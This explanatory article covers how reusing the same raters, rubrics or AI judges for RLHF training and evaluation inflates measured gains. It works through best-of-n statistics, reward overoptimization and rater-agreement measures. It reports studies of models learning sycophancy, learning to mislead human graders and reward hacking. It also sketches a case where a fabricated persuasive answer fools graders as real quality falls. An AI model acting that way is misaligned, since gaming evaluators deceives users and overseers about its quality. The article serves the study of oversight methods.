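# Measuring oversight methods when graders share the judgments used for training

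## Training on human judgments and then scoring with them

Companies train chatbots and other AI systems partly on judgments of the systems' output. A person or another AI model reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, and training shifts the system towards the preferred kind of answer. The developer then collects more judgments to find out whether the training worked. Both sets of judgments often come from the same people, the same AI model, or people following the same instructions. The system can then score well partly because it has learned what its graders like and which mistakes they miss. Inflation is the part of a measured gain that comes from this overlap and doesn't reflect a real improvement in quality.

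Score inflation matters most to research on oversight methods, the procedures by which people judge and correct an AI system's behaviour. These methods include human ratings made with or without an AI assistant's help. Researchers rank the methods by how good the resulting systems are, so a flaw in the scoring can lead them to rank the wrong method first.

### How judgments become training

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. In the first, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training raters (the people whose judgments serve as feedback) rank them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs.

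Raters cannot read the enormous number of answers that a model writes during training. In the second step the developer therefore trains a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until they predict the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

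P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The percentage depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Equal numbers give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. They also penalised the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because a policy trained hard to raise its score tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

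Training passes on the raters' habits along with their knowledge. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, Lambert lists several that often reach the final model: preferring long answers and certain formatting, giving too much weight to an answer's opening words, and favoring answers that agree with the user. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer may be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

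In a newer variant, a language model judges the answers in place of the raters. This AI judge usually receives the prompt, the answer and a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish rubrics written for one prompt from constitutions, which apply general principles such as helpfulness to all prompts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used prompt-specific rubrics. For each medical or scientific question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, guided by a reference answer. In one version of the method, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. The AI judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total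 weight. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

### What it takes to measure an oversight method

To compare two oversight methods, a researcher trains two copies of one base model on the same questions and varies only the source of the feedback. Graders then score each copy's answers to new questions. The result is usually reported as a win rate or an average rating. A win rate is the share of questions on which graders prefer the trained system's answer to that of a fixed baseline, such as the model before training. An average rating is the mean of the scores graders give the answers on a fixed scale. Ouyang and colleagues collected both, with ratings from 1 to 7. A win rate ignores how strong each preference is, so a system that is slightly better on every question wins 100 percent of the time.

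Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on scores from 1 to 10 that an AI judge gave without a rubric, and other copies on rubric-based rewards. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and did the scoring, so some of that lead may reflect a better fit to how gpt-4o-mini applies a checklist. The team also found a relative gain of up to 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key. A better fit to the judge would not raise scores on that test, so rubric training did improve something besides the judge's ratings.

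Suppose a developer trains a model to answer medical questions. Three quantities are easy to confuse. The *real quality* of an answer is how well it would serve the patient, which depends on whether the facts are right and whether it names the symptoms that call for a doctor. A panel of specialists with a day per answer might come close to measuring it. The *rating* is the mark that one person gives after three minutes of reading. The *reward* is the number that the reward model computed during training to imitate such ratings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward as a "proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developer wants.

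Suppose the raters cannot check every dose and lean towards long, confident answers. Before training, the model's answers average 5 out of 10 on reward, rating and real quality. After training, they average 9 on reward, 8 on rating and 6 on real quality. The model has learned some medicine, but it has also learned to write at length and leave out uncertainty. The developer sees ratings rise by three points, but real quality rose by only one. The other two points are inflation, because the same preference for length and confidence affected both the training feedback and the graders' ratings. Comparing reward with ratings will show the developer the gap between 9 and 8, which comes from the reward model's mistakes, but none of the developer's data will show the gap between 8 and 6.

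### Levels of overlap

Overlap is anything that the training feedback and the final scoring have in common. It comes in several degrees, from an outright reuse of data to a likeness that nobody planned:

- The same ratings. A developer who reports the reward model's own score reuses the training ratings, and even a rater's chance slips then count in the system's favour.
- The same people. The training raters judge new outputs. Their chance slips no longer carry over, but each person's settled habits do.
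- New people from the same pool. The graders took no part in training, though the same vendor recruited them from the same labour market. Personal quirks mostly drop out, and whatever is typical of the pool stays.
- The same instructions or rubric. Graders and training raters may be strangers to each other and still work from one document. If the document omits a kind of error, neither group looks for it.
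- The same AI judge. One language model hands out the rewards and later the scores, so all its leanings count twice.
- Different graders who make the same errors. The two groups share no ratings, staff or documents, and both still let the same false claim pass.

Several levels usually occur together. New people from the old pool, for example, tend to receive the old instructions.

The rubric and the AI judge are listed separately because either can change while the other stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports training a small model five times, each with a different AI judge but the same rubric. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. Changing the judge thus moved the score by up to 0.043, about as much as the weakest training run improved it (0.039). A study that replaces the judge but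 keeps the rubric removes only one of these two levels of overlap.

Overlap between training and test judgments does not always visibly inflate scores. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the rubrics physicians had written for HealthBench, then tested it on 1,000 other conversations from the benchmark, with rubrics from the same source. It scored 34.8 percent, while a copy trained on rubrics that a language model had written using reference answers scored 35.9 percent.

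Researchers still use a single AI judge for both training and evaluation. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one Qwen model to pick the winners during training and then to score the trained system on all four of their benchmarks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) instead uses two judges from different model families to re-score the answers without seeing the training rubric. This removes the shared judge and the shared rubric at once, but leaves open whether the new judges make the same errors as the original one.

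Evidence suggests that AI judges often make the same errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The models matched the human verdict between 70 and 74 percent of the time. Two judges of that accuracy would agree only about 60 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed in 89 percent of cases. Human raters agreed with one another in 73 percent. *OSReward* (2026), which tests AI judges on recordings of software agents at work, found a similar pattern. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99 percent of cases, but the judges tended to err together, or "herd", and pooling their votes could not replace a better judge.

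### How overlap differs from leaked test questions

Overlap of judgments is different from the leak of test questions into training data. A model that has seen the test questions can recall the answers, so its score overstates how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Writing new questions solves that problem but not overlap of judgments, because graders who prefer long, confident answers will prefer them on new questions too. A leak can also occur without any overlap of judgments, as when the answer key of a multiple-choice exam appears in the training text.

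Test prompts can be kept separate from training data even when the graders are not, as happened with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts only from users whose data was not used in training, which guards against leaks more strictly than a random split of the prompts. But the contractors who supplied the training feedback also did the main scoring. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) has the same structure with an AI judge. The rewards on training and held-out examples rose together, which is evidence against memorised prompts. However, one judge scored both sets, so the rewards would also have risen together if the policy had learned to please that judge. The paper acknowledges that it has no measurements from other judges or from people.

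*Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts in its training run, with a fifth set aside for validation and one AI judge supplying the reward. The validation score determined which of ten saved versions of the model to report, a method that can favour a version that scored well by luck. As a check, a second judge graded fresh responses from the base model and the chosen version. Its scores showed a difference in the same direction as the first judge's, but both the responses and the judge had changed, so the paper calls the check inconclusive.

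### Why developers accept overlap

Money is much of the reason developers use the same raters for training and final scoring. Lambert puts the cost of human preference data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. A smaller contract, of around 500,000 dollars, runs for about six weeks. The first weeks are spent largely on calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the end, the developer has trained raters and detailed instructions, and hiring a separate team for the final scoring would mean paying for calibration again. A good team is also hard to assemble. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for their sensitivity to harmful content, then kept the team to about 40 people so that the researchers could stay in close contact with them.

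Another reason to use the same standard for training and scoring is consistency. If the graders apply a different standard from the training raters, a low score may mean only that the two groups disagree about what a good answer is. Giving both groups the same instructions removes that ambiguity but hides any flaw in the instructions. With AI judges, consistency and convenience matter more than saving money, because the judging for the whole *Autorubric* training run cost about 12 dollars.

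In some fields, researchers deliberately trained models on the metrics used to evaluate them. Gehrmann recounts how researchers in translation and summarisation used to train models to predict the next word and then evaluate them with separate metrics. To close that gap, they turned to reinforcement learning, with the metric as the reward. The early metrics counted the words that an output shared with a reference text, and models learned to write clumsy text that scored well.

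Overlap is legitimate when the raters' preferences are themselves the target. A publisher that trains a drafting tool for its own six editors wants drafts that those editors like. Their opinion is all or most of what quality means in this case, so a panel of outsiders would measure the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues similarly describe their procedure as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", and members of that group are suitable graders for a claim of that scope.

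Even the publisher needs new ratings of new drafts, because the old ratings contain random errors and the aim is to predict how much the editors will like the tool's future work. A quick preference can also differ from a considered one. For example, an editor may favour a draft until she discovers that a quotation in it is invented. The argument also applies only to claims about preference. People's preferences don't determine whether a medical answer states the right dose, and if an oversight method is meant to catch errors that people would otherwise miss, ratings from people who miss those errors can't show that it works.

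## How shared judgments inflate a measured gain

The medical example above assumed that ratings rose by three points and real quality by one. Basic statistics can instead give the inflation to expect at each level of overlap, based on how much answers differ in real quality, how much raters err individually and how much they err together.

### The four parts of a rating

When one person rates one answer, the rating is a sum of four parts:

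rating = q + b + t + e

- q is the answer's real quality.
- b is the shared bias, the amount by which the whole pool of raters overrates or underrates this answer. If the pool likes confident prose, b is positive for a confident answer and negative for a hesitant one.
- t is the personal taste of this rater, which would be the same if she read the answer again next month.
- e is momentary noise, such as a skipped line or a tired afternoon, and differs each time.

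Each part is a deviation from the average answer, so a value of zero is typical. Only differences between answers affect the gain, because a pool that gives every answer an extra point raises the ratings before and after training equally.

Researchers in educational testing have long split ratings into components like these. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies their method, generalizability theory, to ratings by language models. The method defines signal as the part of an answer's rating that stays the same across prompts, judging models and runs. An error that all the judges share also stays the same, so it counts as signal. In the notation above, the method can measure q + b but cannot separate the two. The tutorial therefore recommends gathering further evidence, such as comparison with trained human raters, before anyone treats the ratings as a measure of the intended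 quality. Correlation between raters has the same limit, because a high value can come from q or from b.

### Why the gain depends on a covariance

Selection is a simple model of training. For each question, the system writes n answers, one training rater rates them all, and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. Developers use this procedure with a reward model in place of the rater, and call it best-of-n sampling. The measured gain is the average final rating of the kept answers minus the average final rating of all answers.

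Let X be the training rating of an answer and Y its final rating. Their covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how strongly the two rise and fall together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. If all four parts are independent and follow normal distributions, the gain takes three steps to work out:

1. The highest of n normal draws lies, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the mean. Call that number m. The kept answer's training rating is then m × SD(X) above average.
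2. For normal quantities, an answer whose training rating is x points above average has an expected final rating of x × Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) above average.
3. The selection used only X, so the second step also holds for the kept answer. Multiplying the two results gives

measured gain = m × Cov(X, Y) / SD(X)

Replacing Y with q gives the real gain, m × Cov(X, q) / SD(X). Inflation is the measured gain minus the real gain, which equals m × Cov(X, Y − q) / SD(X). It depends on whether the final grader's errors, Y − q, correlate with the training rating, X. Large errors that are uncorrelated with the training rating make the measurement noisier but don't inflate it.

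The role of the covariance does not depend on normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that best-of-n selection changes the average of any bounded property g of the answers by exactly

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

where U is the share of the system's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. The power n − 1 concentrates the weight at the top. With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.86 and a median answer has a weight of 0.00003. A property therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. The paper proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, where the weight grows exponentially with the reward.

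Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They show that if raters favour agreeing answers over correcting ones, measured as average log-odds, an ideally trained reward model will learn this shared bias and score the agreeing answers higher on average. They then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set where the user suggests something false. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As n rose, best-of-n selection made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

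### A worked example with 16 answers

Suppose the variances are 1 for q, 0.5 for b, 0.3 for t and 0.7 for e. A rating then has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.581. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so each unit of covariance adds 1.766 / 1.581 = 1.117 points to the gain. The real gain, from a covariance of 1, is 1.12.

| Source of the final ratings | Parts in common with the training rating | Covariance | Reported gain | Ratio to real gain |
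|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training ratings, reused | q, b, t, e | 2.5 | 2.79 | 2.5 |
| The same rater, grading afresh | q, b, t | 1.8 | 2.01 | 1.8 |
| A new grader from the same pool | q, b | 1.5 | 1.68 | 1.5 |
| An outside grader with unrelated errors | q | 1.0 | 1.12 | 1.0 |

Asking the same rater to grade again is the easiest change to make, and it removes 0.78 of the 1.68 points of inflation. The first rating of the winning answer was probably too high by chance, and that error does not carry over to the second rating. Replacing the rater with a colleague removes another 0.34 points, which came from the first rater's personal taste. The remaining 0.56 points come from the bias the raters share.

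The ratios depend on how large the errors are relative to the differences in real quality, not on n. With only 4 answers per question, the real gain is 0.65 and a new grader from the pool reports 0.98, still 1.5 times as much. For a new grader from the pool, the ratio is 1 + Var(b) / Var(q). If the system's answers to a question are about equally good, and Var(q) is only 0.25, the ratio rises to 3 and a real gain of 0.33 is reported as 1.00. Inflation could therefore get worse as systems improve, if their answers come to differ less in substance than in style.

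The four variances are round figures chosen to illustrate the mechanism. They were not measured, so the example does not estimate the size of the effect in any actual system. The example also assumes that b is independent of q, although confident answers may be better or worse than average. A covariance of 0.2 between q and b would raise the ratio for a new grader from 1.5 to about 1.6, and a covariance of −0.2 would lower it to about 1.4.

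Real training also differs from picking the best of a batch, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers some support for the simplification. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best gain they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Theory predicts this pattern when noisy comparisons guide a choice among independent normal draws. The curve explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most settings. An idealised version of reinforcement learning gave the same pattern, but the researchers did not train a policy.

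Using a single training rater is another simplification, since developers normally combine the judgments of many. Suppose ten raters from the pool score each answer and the developer selects on their average. Averaging cuts the variance from taste and noise to a tenth, which makes the selection more accurate and raises the real gain from 1.12 to 1.40. A new grader from the pool reports a gain of 2.09. The ratio of reported to real gain is still 1.5, but the inflation has grown from 0.56 to 0.70 points. Reusing one of the ten original raters now makes little difference, since her fresh ratings would show a gain of 2.14. With large teams, the shared bias therefore matters much more than whether individual raters take part in both training and grading.

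Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for one possible source of shared bias, the strain of reading disturbing material. Averaging over many ratings shrinks the effects of strain if they vary at random around zero, but not if strain pushes raters in one direction. For example, if strain affects 20 percent of ratings and raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those, the overall chance of choosing one rises by 3 points, however many raters take part. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet measured such a shift in preference data.

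### When inflation is zero, and when it is negative

Inflation is zero with a new grader from the same pool if the pool has no shared bias. It is also zero if the bias affects all the compared answers equally, as when a strict format gives every answer the same length and tone, because selection cannot favour a trait that does not vary. Finally, it is zero if the pool is biased but the grader's errors are unrelated to the pool's. For example, an outside specialist with strong tastes can still measure the average gain correctly, provided those tastes are unrelated to what training rewarded.

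An outside grader can still misstate the gain. If the grader's bias is b′, the covariance between their rating and the training rating is 1 + Cov(b, b′). Specialists who share half of the pool's fondness for confident prose (b′ = 0.5b) report a gain of 1.40, which is still inflated. If they dislike confident prose as much as the pool likes it (b′ = −b), they report 0.56, half of the real gain. For example, doctors might mark down any answer that sounds like marketing, even when its advice is sound. If training pushed the system towards that tone, the doctors' dislike of it would hide part of the improvement in the advice.

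A lower score from outside graders therefore does not prove that the original score was inflated. The original graders may have been too generous, the outsiders too harsh, or both. In this example the pool reports 1.68 and the hostile specialists 0.56, and the true value happens to be exactly halfway between them. In practice the two biases will rarely be equal and opposite, so averaging the two scores is not a reliable correction.

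### How overlap can reverse a ranking

Methods differ in how much of the raters' shared bias they pass on to the system, so their gains can be inflated by different factors, and researchers may not be able to tell which method is best. For example, three methods train on the same questions with n = 16. In the first, an AI assistant flags confident claims that lack support, which removes the raters' shared bias from the feedback. The second uses the raters' unaided judgment. In the third, the assistant summarises each answer's strengths, which makes confident answers look even better and doubles the weight of b. Taste and noise are the same in all three. New people from the pool then grade all three systems without an assistant.

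| Oversight method | Weight of b in the training rating | Real gain | Gain reported by new graders from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that flags unsupported claims | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Unaided ratings | 1 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Assistant that summarises strengths | 2 | 0.88 | 1.77 |

The graders rank the methods in the reverse of their true order. A researcher testing the flagging assistant would see the measured gain fall from 1.68 to 1.25 and conclude that the assistant made training worse, although it raised the real gain from 1.12 to 1.25. Hiring more graders from the same pool would only make the wrong order look more certain. Outside graders with unrelated errors would, on average, report the real gains.

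The reversal happens because the graders still have the bias that the flagging assistant removed from the training feedback. A system trained with that assistant no longer produces answers that the bias favours, so it loses the points that the other two systems get for such answers. Evaluation by the original pool therefore gives lower scores to methods designed to correct the pool's errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a gap between human approval and correctness. In their programming experiment, the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest of its tests and 0 otherwise, a rule they designed to imitate how people check code. Human graders had ten minutes per program, and their verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with correctness (0.49), defined as passing every test. Training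 on the reward raised human approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed correctness, so an evaluation based on the graders' approval would greatly overstate the model's improvement.

### What changes under stronger optimisation

In the four-part model, real quality rises whenever the training rating does. With the variances above, each additional point of training rating brings 0.4 points of real quality (1 / 2.5), for any n. Under this model, harder training would waste some effort but would never lower real quality.

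*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

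Two formulas fitted the gold score R. Both use d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from where it started:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets the early rise and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the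 gold score.

One question from the 2022 experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer by proxy score was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

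Gao and colleagues prove the proportional rule above for a proxy that equals quality plus independent normal noise, and conclude that such noise cannot explain a decline. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, length may correlate with quality in ordinary answers, and a proxy that learned this will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Shapira and colleagues describe a related effect, in which the average reward of each kind of answer determines which kinds become more common under weak optimisation, but a few answers with extreme rewards can dominate under strong optimisation.

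With a small change to the worked example, the real gain rises and then falls as n grows. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a fabricated but very persuasive proof. Its real quality is −3, but its training rating is 7, enough to beat any ordinary answer. With n = 16, such an answer is present less than 2 percent of the time, and the average real gain is 1.05. With n = 100, the gain is 1.15. With n = 1,000, a fabricated proof wins 63 percent of the time, and average real quality falls to 1.14 points below where it began.

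The graders' reports depend on whether the proof also fools them. If only the reward model overrates it, new graders from the pool will see quality drop, and the developer can stop training earlier or collect new ratings. If the graders also rate it 7, they report gains of 1.76, 2.82 and 5.56 at the three values of n. The measured gain then grows fastest just as real quality collapses, so the overlap conceals a decline instead of only exaggerating an improvement.

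The gold-model experiments could not show this second case because the gold model both supplied the labels and did the final scoring, so anything it scored highly counted as quality. The experiments measured the gap between reward and rating, but not the gap between rating and real quality. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since raters may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. The same limitation applies to the 70-billion-parameter stand-in that Aouad and colleagues used, so their finding that more comparisons allow a larger gain is about gains in the raters' approval. More comparisons from one pool give a more accurate estimate of q + b but do not remove b from it.

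For AI judges, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar additive model:

judge's score = true reward + B + noise

B is the combined effect of all the judge's biases. With a single judge there is no pool, so B includes both what the four-part model calls shared bias and what it calls personal taste. The distinction matters when a second judge does the final scoring, because then only the part of B that both judges share inflates the gain.

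Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when B rises during training while the true reward stays level or falls. Inflation also includes cases where the true reward rises. In the best-of-16 example, real quality rises by 1.12 and the shared bias by 0.56, so a third of the gain reported by a new grader is false, even though the example does not count as reward hacking. A developer who looks only for stalled or falling quality would miss this inflation.

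The true reward is normally unobservable, so Wang and colleagues also run experiments in which they add the bias themselves. They treat an ordinary AI judge's score as the clean reward and add a known bonus, usually 0.5, whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature such as self-praise. The difference between the scores with and without the bonus is exactly how much the policy gains from the added bias. This difference grew large in six of their eight training runs. The clean score still contains the ordinary judge's own biases, so a policy that learns to exploit them will also raise the clean score.

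## What agreement between graders can and cannot show

Before trusting a set of ratings, researchers usually have two or more people grade the same outputs and check how often they agree. High agreement suggests that the graders make few random errors and have similar tastes. It does not show that they are right, because a bias they all share also makes them agree.

### The main agreement statistics

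Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same label. Two graders who pass almost everything will agree often even if neither reads closely, so most other statistics subtract the agreement one would expect by chance:

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the expected agreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Nobody can observe p_e directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, it follows from a model of how graders would hand out labels by chance, and each statistic has its own model:

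- Cohen's kappa assumes that each grader keeps their own pass rate but hands out passes at random. If the pass rates are p₁ and p₂, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
- Gwet's AC1 uses p_e = 2p(1 − p) for pass/fail labels, where p is the average of the two pass rates. AC2 extends AC1 to scales with several steps and gives partial credit for near misses.
- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e. D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing ratings, and it can treat a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point difference.

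The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings and compares two variances:

ICC = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_graders)

V_outputs is the variance of the outputs' underlying scores, which are the averages they would get from a very large number of graders from the pool. V_graders is the variance of individual ratings around those averages. The average of k graders' ratings is more reliable than one grader's rating. Its ICC is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), where ICC is the single-grader figure, so it matters which of the two a paper reports. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for the same graders. Alpha for a single grader was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, while the ICC for panel averages was 0.802, which is good by a common guideline.

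### Why the statistics diverge when most outputs pass

Suppose two graders mark 100 outputs as pass or fail.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 outputs, so p_o is 0.90. Each grader passes 90 percent, which gives:

- kappa: p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44
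- AC1: p_e = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88

Alpha is 0.45, close to kappa. If the graders had instead both passed 45, both failed 45 and disagreed on 10, with each passing 5 of those, the expected agreement would be 0.5 in both formulas, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.80. Kappa and AC1 differ more as the labels become more lopsided, because kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1 while AC1's falls towards 0.

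Both values are correct. AC1 is high because the graders rarely disagree, while kappa is low because when one grader fails an output, the other also fails it only half the time. If an oversight method is meant to catch rare but serious errors, disagreement about failures matters more than high overall agreement.

*PairPref* (2026) contains an extreme case in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Percent agreement was 99.5 and kappa was 0, while AC1 would be about 0.995. None of these numbers shows whether the two annotators would recognise a bad item, since the set contained at most one. Publishing the four counts in the two-by-two table, or at least the agreement on failures, is more useful than publishing any single coefficient.

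### Which statistic suits the scoring of AI outputs

Lopsided labels are common in this field. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered yes to one question in 11.8 percent of cases. Kappa was 0.411, while AC1 was 0.846. Several teams have switched to Gwet's statistics for this reason. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to compare language models that select papers for literature reviews, and *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses it to compare human and AI judgments of search results.

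Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six AI judges with human graders of legal research tools. They recommend AC2 for skewed scores, together with rank correlations, which measure whether two graders put the outputs in the same order. The choice of statistic affected which judge looked better. Prometheus2-8x7B had a higher alpha than Llama 2 70B (0.43 against 0.32) but a lower rank correlation (0.53 against 0.68).

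There is no consensus on AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 replaces kappa's model of chance instead of repairing it, so researchers cannot compare AC1 scores with kappa scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, prefer alpha because it corrects for chance and works with many rating scales. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement together because almost all the safety labels in some of its settings are the same.

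Percent agreement alone is still a common way to validate AI judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85 percent agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures, because 85 percent agreement on three equally common labels (A, B and tie) would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85 percent figure excludes comparisons that the human called a tie, which may account for much of the gap.

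Even a statistic that corrects for chance may not identify the most useful judge. In a separate 2024 paper, also titled *Judging the Judges*, nine AI judges marked nine models' answers to trivia questions. A plain text search for the reference answer agreed with humans less often than the best AI judges did, but it ranked the models in the same order as humans did, except that two were swapped. An error that affects every model equally lowers agreement but does not change the ranking.

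When trustworthy labels exist, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that agreement is the wrong thing to measure. A judge is useful if it preserves real differences between systems. Let s be the share of good outputs that the judge passes and f the share of bad outputs that it passes by mistake. A system that produces a share x of good outputs then gets a measured pass rate of

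s × x + f × (1 − x)

Suppose a judge accepts a share s of good outputs and a share f of bad ones. If two systems differ by Δ in their true share of good outputs, the measured difference is (s − f) × Δ. The factor s − f is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on good outputs and on bad ones, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

In one of their cases, 8.3 percent of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76 percent of the violations and judge B caught 57 percent, but A also raised more false alarms. B had the higher overall accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), while A had the higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49). Choosing by kappa or AC1 would also have led to B. Calculated from the published counts, kappa is 0.42 for B and 0.38 for A, and AC1 is 0.87 for B and 0.80 for A.

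The formula assumes that s and f are the same for both systems, and training on graders' feedback can break that assumption. Suppose that before and after training, half of a model's answers are good and graders pass 90 percent of the good ones. If training makes the bad answers more persuasive, so that graders pass 40 percent of them instead of 20, the measured pass rate rises from 55 to 65 percent with no increase in good answers. A developer who validated the graders on outputs from before training would not notice that they now pass more bad answers.

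### Equal agreement, unequal inflation

In the four-part model of a rating, two graders from the same pool have only real quality q and shared bias b in common. The correlation between their ratings, which is also the ICC, is

(Var(q) + Var(b)) / (Var(q) + Var(b) + Var(t) + Var(e))

Two hypothetical developers each have their own graders and outputs. In both cases, taste and noise together have a variance of 1.0. Each developer keeps the best of 16 answers, as in the earlier example.

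| | Var(q) | Var(b) | Correlation between graders | Real gain | Gain reported by a new grader from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Second developer | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

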